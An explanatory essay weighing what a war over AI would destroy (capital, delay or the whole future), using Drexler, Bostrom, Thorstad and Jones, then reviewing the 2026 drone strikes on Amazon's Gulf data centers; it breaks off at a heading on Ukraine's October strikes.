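# What a war over AI would destroy: present capital or the future AI could bring

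## What the AI-enabled future is expected to bring and what it rests on

Some researchers expect advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work people do now, to make the world many times richer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that if everyone stands to gain so much from this AI-enabled future, nobody has much reason to risk it by going to war over a larger share. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off, and a Paretotopian future is one that a wide range of people would strongly prefer to the present.

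Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, explained in more detail where the wealth would come from. In his account, AI comes to automate nearly any human task, including research and development, so technology improves at the speed of AI and productive capacity grows explosively. The results he describes sound extravagant, but he says he is serious about them. Poverty could end even if wealth stayed unequal, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having orbital spacecraft. Very cheap solar power could increase energy use and also run machines that remove carbon from the air.

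Drexler uses a thousandfold increase in resources as an illustration, not a forecast. World output has typically grown by around 3.5% a year. At that pace a thousandfold increase takes 200 years, which is far too long to affect a decision about war, so his argument needs an increase that leaders expect within the period they plan for. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, though the supply of AI hardware is growing quickly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) using the most capable current models. These agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. But there may not be enough useful work for them, and even a workforce of that size would not come close to increasing resources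 a thousandfold.

### Why grabbing a larger share stops paying

Drexler's model has two parties, A and B, which could be two countries. Each holds half of everything there is, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. While the total stays fixed, whatever A gains, B loses. Then the total grows to 1,000.

To compare outcomes, Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. The value of holding a quantity Q is its natural logarithm, ln(Q). If A and B keep splitting the total evenly, each goes from 0.5 to 500 and gains ln(1,000) = 6.9. If A tried to take 90% instead and succeeded, it would have 900 rather than 500. The difference is worth ln(1.8) = 0.59, less than a tenth of what A gains by accepting half.

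Now add the risk of war. Say the attempt leads to a war with probability p, and the war destroys the prospect of growth and leaves A where it began, with 0.5. The attempt breaks even when

(1 − p) × ln(900) + p × ln(0.5) = ln(500)

which gives p = 0.59 / 7.5, or about 8%. (The 7.5 is ln(1,800), the distance between holding 900 and holding 0.5.) If A puts the chance of such a war any higher than that, A does better to share. Drexler draws the situation as curves and gives no break-even figure, but his assumptions are enough to work one out, and to see how it changes with the size of the expansion.

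| Total grows by a factor of | Gain from an even split | Extra gain from taking 90% | Chance of forfeiting the growth at which the grab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 46% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.59 | 8% |

The amount of growth also changes B's position. If the total grows by half and A takes 90% of the new total, B ends with 0.15, less than a third of what it had, and has strong reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold, B's tenth is 100, two hundred times its present holding, though B may well resent the division.

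The result depends heavily on the logarithm. If A valued wealth in proportion to its amount, so that the nine-hundredth unit were worth as much as the first, the break-even chance in the thousandfold case would be 44%, and a gamble on war would look much better. Drexler also admits in a footnote that most people would care far more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling an enormous windfall. He acknowledges that this preference helps his argument only if leaders face the whole expansion as one decision. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so leaders who see only the next doubling could face the choice in the table's second row ten times. In that row, a grab is worthwhile unless the chance of forfeiting the doubling exceeds 46%.

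Countries also fight over things other than resources. Drexler's examples include religion, ethnicity, grievance and security threats, and he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic" for his scheme. A government that fears attack may fight no matter how rich it expects to become.

### A future lost and a future postponed

The 8% figure also depends on how much war destroys. It holds if war leaves A with 0.5 for good, as it would after "global destruction", Drexler's example of what a conflict could lead to. Most wars are far smaller. Suppose that a war burns data centers and factories, delaying the growth by five years, and that the delay reduces the growth's value to A by a twentieth. A loses about 0.35, while the larger share is worth 0.59. Counting only resources, A comes out ahead even if war is certain, provided that it wins and then gets its 90%, so the prospect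 of abundance does not restrain it.

The figure of one-twentieth is invented. The real figure depends on the share of the future's value lost with each year of delay, and comparing wars requires a formula that includes that share. But the example shows that "everyone has more to lose" can be true of one war and nearly false of another. It helps to distinguish three losses.

Present capital is the buildings, machines, chips, power plants and stored data that exist now and could be destroyed. It is worth roughly what it would cost to rebuild. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the lifetime capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $2 trillion. That figure overstates what an enemy could destroy, since some of the equipment wore out long ago and much of it has nothing to do with AI.

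Delay is the number of years by which a war postpones the AI-enabled future without preventing it. People who die in the meantime never see that future, so a delay can be a grave loss to them even if their grandchildren end up just as rich as they would have been without the war.

Permanent loss is an outcome after which the AI-enabled future, or most of its value, never arrives. Examples are human extinction and a collapse of industry and government from which nobody recovers.

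A war can badly damage one of the three without doing similar damage to the others. Bombing destroyed much of the capital Germany and Japan had in the Second World War, yet both countries grew rich soon afterwards, largely because people who knew how to run an industrial economy were still there. Conversely, a short war that gave one tyrant lasting control of all advanced AI might leave nearly every building standing and still ruin the future for almost everyone else. The number of burned buildings is therefore a poor measure of how much of the future a war has destroyed. It is better to look at what the AI-enabled future needs and how long each part takes to replace.

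### What a country would have to rebuild

The AI itself is the easiest part to save. A trained model consists of its weights, a list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a public download site. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own chips, so it would still be useful in a country cut off from American hardware. Moonshot says the model rivals the top American models on coding, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

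Copies of such files spread fast. When Moonshot released the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Methods spread too. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes a technical report and some of the company's software released with the weights, including tools for running agents at scale. No bombing campaign could reach every copy of these files. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so fewer copies of those exist. They can still store backups in distant places, though each backup is another file that could be stolen.

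An AI model can't be trained or run without computing power, or compute. Most AI compute is in data centers, buildings that house computers and supply them with power and cooling. Data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. Amazon runs one in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic, with a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Data centers are also concentrated in a few countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

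Companies are adding compute so quickly that the existing stock matters less than one might think. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defense. AI is the main reason the total is so high, though not all of it goes to AI. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which counts chips sold. More recently, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

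At the slower rate, if an attack destroyed half of all the AI chips in the world and chip production carried on as planned, new chips would restore the old total in about five months. A year after the attack, the world would have 2.1 times its original compute instead of 2.6 times, so losing half its chips would have set it back by just under three months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that investors keep paying, that the data centers under construction survive and that the attacker doesn't strike again.

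It also assumes that the fabs survive. A fab is a factory that makes computer chips, and it is much harder to replace than a data center. An advanced fab takes years to build and bring to full output. Its most important machines come from very few suppliers, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography equipment that prints the finest patterns. Supply is tight even with every fab intact, and Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as the bottleneck on output. If the fabs were destroyed, new chips would stop arriving and the old ones would wear out. AI progress would not stop immediately because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute. But the growth in compute that makes bombed data centers quick to replace would end.

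Electricity supply falls somewhere between data centers and fabs in how hard it is to replace. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI calculated that the AI chips it had counted, then equal to about 15 million H100s, would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the buildings. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. Gas turbines or solar panels with batteries can stand in for a lost power station. The grid takes longer to repair because manufacturers make large transformers to order, and buyers often wait more than a year even in peacetime.

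The AI-enabled future also depends on people with the skills to build it. Much of what a chip engineer or an AI researcher knows isn't in any manual or published paper. Colleagues learn it by working beside each other, and a new team can spend years rediscovering it. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, hand-delivered soup to top researchers while offering them enormous pay packages, which suggests that such people are scarce and that a laboratory needs more than published methods. AI may ease this constraint as models take over more skilled work, because part of the know-how would then be stored in model weights that anyone can copy. But those models need working chips and power, which a badly damaged country would be short of, and they are of little help with skills that nobody has recorded for them to learn from.

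Working institutions are the hardest part to quantify: courts that enforce contracts, banks that lend, ports that stay open, and governments that can keep order and collect taxes. The AI build-out relies on them more each year as it grows. Four of the five companies in the $828 billion total spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and the industry is turning to borrowed money to fund its plans. Borrowing on that scale requires lenders who expect the world to stay stable long enough for them to be repaid. Even if a war left most of the machines untouched, it could cut off the money and parts for new data centers by closing the bond market and the shipping lanes.

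## How a delay compares with a permanent loss

A burned data center and a chance of human extinction are hard to compare without a common scale, and a short formula can supply one. Let K be the capital that a war destroys and V the value of the AI-enabled future if it arrives on time. T is the delay in years, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the cost of waiting, the share of the future's value that disappears with each year of delay. The chance of a permanent loss is q. The expected loss from the war is then

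L = K + V[1 − (1 − q)e^(−ρT)]

The future still arrives with probability 1 − q. If it does, it is worth e^(−ρT) times what it would have been worth without the war, because the remaining value falls by the same proportion with each year of delay. People can therefore still expect a share (1 − q)e^(−ρT) of V, and the war destroys the rest. V represents how well people's lives go, and is expressed in dollars only so that it can be added to K.

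Suppose a war destroys $1 trillion of capital and delays a future worth $1,000 trillion by three years, with ρ at 1%. (That is a modest value for a world many times richer, since it is less than ten years of current world output.) The delay costs $29.6 trillion, which brings the total loss to about $31 trillion. If the war also carries a 1% chance of permanently losing that future, the expected total loss rises to about $40 trillion. That 1% chance costs nearly ten times as much as the destroyed capital, and about as much as one more year of delay.

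| Loss, in trillions of dollars | V = $1,000 trillion | V = $10,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed capital | 1 | 1 |
| Three-year delay at ρ = 1% | 29.6 | 296 |
| 1% chance of permanent loss | 9.7 | 97 |
| Total | 40.3 | 394 |

If V is ten times larger, the delay and the chance of permanent loss each account for ten times as much damage, while the damage to buildings and chips stays the same. Capital's share of the total falls from 2.5% to about 0.25%.

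The formula leaves out the people a war kills. The Stanford economist Charles Jones values American lives at about $10 million each in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, 100,000 deaths would add $1 trillion to K.

V counts the whole world's losses, except where a particular state is deciding whether to fight. A government that cares only about its own citizens may use different numbers for the same war. If country A bombs country B's data centers and keeps its own, the war might delay B's future by five years, A's not at all, and the world's by something in between. If A then shuts B out of advanced AI forever, B suffers a permanent loss that A's leaders may not count at all. But even one country's V can be very large. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth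 $3,400 trillion, and Jones gives future generations no weight in his valuation.

### The break-even chance

Now take two wars that destroy the same amount of capital. One is certain to delay the future by T years but cannot end it. The other causes no delay but has a chance q of ending the future for good. Leaving out K, the delay costs V(1 − e^(−ρT)) and the gamble costs Vq. They are equally bad when

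q* = 1 − e^(−ρT)

q* does not depend on V, so two people can disagree greatly about how rich AI will make the world and still agree on q*, as long as they agree on ρ.

| Cost of waiting per year (ρ) | 3-month delay | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 3% | 0.75% | 3% | 8.6% | 26% | 59% |

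For short delays, q* is close to ρ times T, so dividing a small chance of permanent loss by ρ gives the equally bad delay. A 1% chance is as bad as a delay of about four months at ρ = 3%, one year at ρ = 1%, or ten years at ρ = 0.1%. Someone who puts ρ at 3% would rather run a 5% risk of losing the future permanently than accept a certain three-year delay, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would accept that delay to avoid any risk above 0.3%.

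Economists usually get a figure like 3% from discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that money received later is worth less because its owner could have invested it in the meantime, and because people will probably be richer by then and get less from each dollar. These are good reasons to discount money, but not wellbeing itself. Many people also seem to be impatient and would take one treat now over two later. Yet in experiments they are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to other people, such as their children or future generations. Ord sides with most moral philosophers, and with economists such as Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey, in giving this impatience no weight.

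A government might discount anyway, but anyone who rejects impatience needs another reason to think waiting is bad. The main ones are that resources go to waste, that people die before the future arrives, and that some other disaster may happen first. These reasons give values of ρ that differ by a factor of millions.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by making a delay in settling space look catastrophic, because stars are burning and nobody is using their energy. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to have about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support 10 billion people. On these assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, he estimates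 the loss at about 10^29 potential lives a second.

It might seem to follow that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay of 10 million years uses up only 1% of a billion years. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is one of extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential, which is close to what permanent loss means here.)

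In the formula, Bostrom's ρ is about one-billionth a year, so a three-year delay is as bad as a three-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss. With V at $1,000 trillion, the delay would cost $3 million, which is trivial next to $1 trillion of wrecked capital. Somebody who counts all future lives would put V far higher, but the break-even chance would still be three in a billion.

The argument assumes that a life that never begins is a loss, and that such losses add up without limit or nearly so. It also assumes that distance in time makes little difference to how much a loss counts. Bostrom says that his conclusion still holds with some discounting, but 1% a year would be too much, because it cuts the value of anything a thousand years away to about one twenty-thousandth.

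### If only people now alive count

Many people do not accept that a person who never exists has lost anything. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone does. Bostrom argues that extinction would then be bad because it would cut perhaps 40 years from the life of each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003. That is a huge disaster, but he puts it in the same range as poverty and disease, and it no longer outweighs everything else. People now alive have much more to lose from extinction if there is some chance they could live to enjoy the far richer future. They also have reason to hurry, since they could die of old age first.

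More than twenty years later, Bostrom put numbers on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left, which means a yearly chance of death of 2.5%. He also assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

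If superintelligence arrived today and carried no risk, the average person could expect those 1,400 years. If it arrived three years from now, 7.2% of people would have died waiting, and average life expectancy as of today would be about 1,302 years. The delay reduces life expectancy by 7%, as much as a 7% chance that everyone dies at once would. On this view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about five months, whereas Bostrom's earlier argument justified a delay of up to 10 million years.

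The result does not depend on life extension. If AI makes people rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, someone with 40 years left would have spent all of them in abundance, and a three-year delay takes away roughly the same 7%. Longer lives make V much larger, but the living lose about 2.5% of it per year of delay either way. The loss also varies widely between people. An 85-year-old may lose the whole future to a three-year delay, while a healthy teenager loses little, so a country with an aging population has more to lose from a war that delays AI, if it counts only its present citizens.

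### A delay that moves the end date

Ord shows that a delay might not shorten the good part of history, although the comparisons so far assume that it does. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value of the world at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The height is v₀ today and v₁ at the very end, and the future lasts τ years. A delay of T years slides the curve to the right and adds T years at today's level.

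If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, those extra years replace the last T years of the future, so the delay costs about (v₁ − v₀) × T. If the world's value is 1 a year today (v₀) and later levels off at 1,000 a year (v₁), a three-year delay costs 2,997, or about three thousand years at today's level. If the future lasts a million years, a permanent loss costs about a billion, so the three-year delay is about as bad as a three-in-a-million chance of permanent loss.

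The value lost to a delay does not depend on the length τ, so the effect of making V ten times larger, as in the table, depends on why V grows. If V grows because people are ten times better off at every moment, a delay loses ten times as much value. If it grows because the future lasts ten times longer, a permanent loss destroys more value, but a delay loses the same amount as before because ρ, which is roughly 1/τ in this model, falls to a tenth of what it was.

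A delay may also postpone humanity's end. Imagine a technology that is certain to kill everyone soon after somebody discovers it. If a war sets back all progress by three years, it sets back that discovery too. Humanity still gets everything it would have had, plus three more years at today's level, so the delay is a gain of v₀ × T. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a plain-language version of the argument, lists asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and the sun burning out as endings whose timing doesn't depend on progress. It lists nuclear war and the exhaustion of resources as endings that progress could bring closer. The essay takes no position on which kind is more likely.

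Even where Ord's point makes a delay good, the benefit is small. In the example, it is three extra years at today's level, and a three-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss would cancel it. If war caused the delay, those years would be spent fighting and rebuilding. They would be worth less than ordinary years, and possibly worse than nothing for people who spent them hungry. The argument also assumes that a war would slow everything down equally, which wars rarely do. The Second World War held back much civilian industry but sped up the development of the atomic bomb. A war that destroyed AI chips and sped up work on biological weapons would postpone the good years and bring the danger closer.

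### Other things that could end the future

Bostrom's 10 million years also depend on humanity having a good chance of lasting that long. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people who think the present is very dangerous are entitled to assume this. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a model in which every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future beyond the present century is then

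v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries like ours, but at 20% it is worth only four. Those who worry most often give figures near 20%. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate for extinction at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%. Even if each century with advanced AI were worth a thousand of ours, the future would be worth only about four of those richer centuries if the risk stayed at 20%.

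A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. That rate can serve as ρ, because something else may cause a permanent loss during each year of delay. A three-year delay is then as bad as a 0.7% chance of permanent loss, and one percentage point of risk is as bad as about four and a half years of delay. That is still a good reason to fear extinction more than a short setback, but four and a half years is far less than 10 million.

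*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows that assuming a very long future means assuming very low existential risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below two in a million. The paper also reworks a published estimate of the cost of saving lives through a $250 billion program against biological catastrophe. In one version of that estimate, the cost was between $31 and $1,600 per year of life. Adding a total risk of 20% per century raised it to between $12,500 and $625,000, because most of the people the program saved would have no distant descendants anyway.

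He states one important exception to his argument. The present might be what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when risk is high but will become very low if humanity gets through. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the model with constant risk. If the perils last 50 centuries, the same cut is again worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity is unlikely to survive them whatever it does now.

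Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short time of perils weak, such as that humanity will grow wiser or that richer societies will spend more on safety. But he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Many of those who expect an AI-enabled future are counting on that possibility. If they are right, the risk during the years of waiting determines ρ, and the much lower risk afterwards determines V. V would then be enormous, and each year of delay would lose 0.22% of it. The break-even chance for a three-year delay would still be 0.7%, but both sides of the comparison would be far larger than in Thorstad's basic model.

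Critics have also asked how sure anyone can be that the risk will stay high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of near-zero risk in later centuries keeps the expected value of the future very large. For example, a 10% chance of a future worth a million centuries adds 100,000 centuries to the expected value, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases.

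*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point about lower estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as a discount rate, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at 0.1% a year, and 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which implies a ρ of about 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Averaging favors the low estimates because they contribute most of the expected years. So Thorstad gives a good reason to abandon one-billionth, but a fixed 0.2% requires more confidence that the danger will last than the evidence supports.

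### When a delay is worth having

All of this assumes that the AI-enabled future would be good and that war would delay it. If advanced AI might itself kill everyone, delaying it could be an advantage.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of growth. In one of his models, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If utility is close to logarithmic, as in Drexler's model, a risk of up to 35% is worth accepting. If each doubling of wealth is instead worth half as much as the one before, utility has an upper limit. The acceptable risk then falls to 4.9%, and it would be only 7.1% even if AI made wealth infinite.

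On the lower figure, AI-driven growth makes up about 5% of the total value people's lives would have. Extinction would destroy the other 95% too, so it would be about twenty times worse than a disaster after which people live much as they do today but never get advanced AI. Both losses are permanent, but they need different values of V. The same assumption also makes a larger share less worth fighting over. In Drexler's example of two parties and a thousandfold expansion, a grab stops being worthwhile when the chance of forfeiting the growth reaches about 0.04%, rather than 8%.

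If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. So for someone who is already financially comfortable, most of what AI offers may be a longer life rather than more wealth, and people who die during a delay would miss those extra years.

Jones notes at the end that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Adding one more quantity to the formula shows when. Let a be the chance that AI causes a permanent loss when it arrives, and let g be the rate at which safety research reduces a. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

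a × g / (1 − a) > ρ

Suppose a is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After a three-year delay, a is 14.6%, and the chance of a good outcome has risen from 80% to 85.4%. If V is $1,000 trillion, the delay produces a net gain of $29 trillion when ρ is 1% and a net loss of $19 trillion when ρ is 3%.

How long to wait therefore depends on whose interests count. For people now alive, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months with these figures. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best wait would be 9.4 years, and at 5% there would be no reason to wait. With the 0.22% a year that comes from Thorstad's background risk, the best wait in the 20% case is about 21 years. With Bostrom's original one-billionth, it is 160 years, though nobody should expect safety research to keep up the same pace for that long. An earlier model,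 Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighs the risks of waiting against the risk from AI for humanity as a whole, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

Discounting the future can favor a longer wait. When the main benefit of superintelligence is a longer life, a 3% discount rate extends the best wait in Bostrom's 20% case from eight months to 2.6 years. This is because discounting makes distant centuries of life nearly worthless, while dying next year remains almost as bad as before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero.

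Bostrom's numbers have angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does leave out future generations, and he says that any overall judgment would have to include other considerations. He advises moving quickly until the advanced system exists and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, because researchers can make much faster progress on safety once they have the system itself to study.

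In a war, nobody can choose when the delay happens, and safety research is unlikely to continue at its usual speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses at an AI laboratory, compares the later protection gained from a month's delay with the danger people face during that month. If research makes no progress during the pause, the pause only adds danger. Bostrom lists ways even a deliberate pause could go wrong. Work may move into secret or military programs, or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. People in a poorer world may also come to see politics as a fight over a fixed total, the attitude Drexler hoped abundance would remove.

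War could easily cause several of these at once. In the example with a 20% risk and ρ at 1%, a three-year delay during which safety research stops causes a loss of $24 trillion instead of a gain of $29 trillion. If wartime secrecy also raises the risk from 20% to 25%, the loss is $72 trillion.

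## The drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026

Data centers came under attack in two wars in 2026. Iran hit three Amazon data centers in March, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's in the autumn. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Iranian attack was believed to be the first deliberate use of air strikes against data centers. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) disagrees, stating that Russia and Ukraine had treated data centers as targets since the start of their war. The 2026 strikes make it possible to compare early guesses about the damage with what the owners later repaired, moved or abandoned.

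### Amazon's half year offline in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In the first days of March, drones hit two data centers that Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

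Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region went down. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked it to such sites' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS for some of its computing, but Kahn could not establish whether the strikes interrupted any of it.

Cloud companies prepare for fires and power cuts by keeping copies of data in several places. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed because the strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Customers are responsible for keeping copies in other countries, so a business that had stored its data only in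 those two zones had no working copy left.

Amazon's early estimates of the repair time were much too short. It first said it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, then stopped giving a time (EnterpriseAM, *Amazon is telling clients to move services out of the Middle East*). At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several more months and had stopped billing customers in both regions (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). By then Iran had attacked again. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) describes a second drone strike on Bahrain in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* instead mentions cruise missiles, and says Iranian state media claimed to have "destroyed" the site.

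On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on restoring any data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in the Bahrain region, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The damage in Bahrain extended across several zones, which was more than Amazon had designed its backups to survive. The company did not say how much data this was or how many customers had lost some. It was still trying to recover data from the other damaged zones.

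Most customers had long since moved elsewhere. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that they had restored backups in other AWS regions or copied out the data they could still reach. Amazon is replacing the wrecked equipment but has set no date for reopening the data centers.

Money probably has little to do with why Amazon has given no reopening date. It plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a few weeks before the September statement it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana. But new servers in Bahrain would still be within range of Iranian missiles, and the customers who would use them are already running their systems elsewhere. Businesses that moved do face longer delays. Soliman puts the round trip for data between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200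 from the American east coast. The delay is a nuisance for services that have to respond instantly, but they still work.

A company that lost the only copy of its records may never recover. But the world as a whole lost only present capital, because the AI-enabled future did not depend on those records.

### Will companies still build in the Gulf?

Iran may have done more damage by making investors nervous than by burning servers. The Gulf states want AI to replace some of their oil income. Their largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its purported location.

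Emirati officials have been revising their plan for an AI data center campus since Iran's attacks began, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on six unnamed sources. The country will probably build a network of smaller sites instead of one campus covering ten square miles. Some may go underground, and officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes air defenses. Work on the first phase continues with some extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said everything was going as planned. Reuters could not find out how the changes would affect the cost or completion date, so how long the attacks will delay the project is not publicly known.

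Soliman thinks Iran failed, and argued in May that the war had not changed the reasons for building in the Gulf: cheap energy, closeness to users in Asia and Africa, and governments that can spend $30 to $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing and wait decades for a return. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are together planning 8 to 10 gigawatts. Brookfield Asset Management, a large investor, had confirmed that its $20 billion partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Speakers at a forum covered in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) also expected the big technology companies to stay.

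Events since May mostly support his view of what the governments want. In September the Saudi state-backed company Humain was seeking $2.5 billion from investors and said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war* (2026).

The foreign companies' plans are less clear. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi well over a year after the announcement, though it was expected to take a fifth of the campus. OpenAI spoke of "good progress". Soliman accepts that American companies, which answer to shareholders every quarter, have less patience than Gulf governments, and that some were waiting to see how the war ended. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global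 Risk* that insurance has become more expensive and that no cloud company can promise its customers such attacks won't happen again. In October, Iran's security chief threatened data centers and undersea cables if fighting resumed.

Soliman also takes comfort from the Gulf's air defenses. By May 6, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, and the defenders had stopped about 95% of them. But the other 253 reached the ground, and a few were enough to disable most of an AWS region. Defenses that protect a city reasonably well may not be adequate for a data center that a bank needs online at all times.

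A slower build-out in the Gulf would delay AI there, but it would delay AI worldwide only if the chips meant for Abu Dhabi could not be used elsewhere. AI chips are scarce, so other buyers would probably take them. Those buyers would need electricity to run the chips, however, and spare electricity is one of the Gulf's main attractions. Losing Gulf sites would matter more if power became scarcer than chips.

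### Ukraine's October strikes and the forecasts that followed

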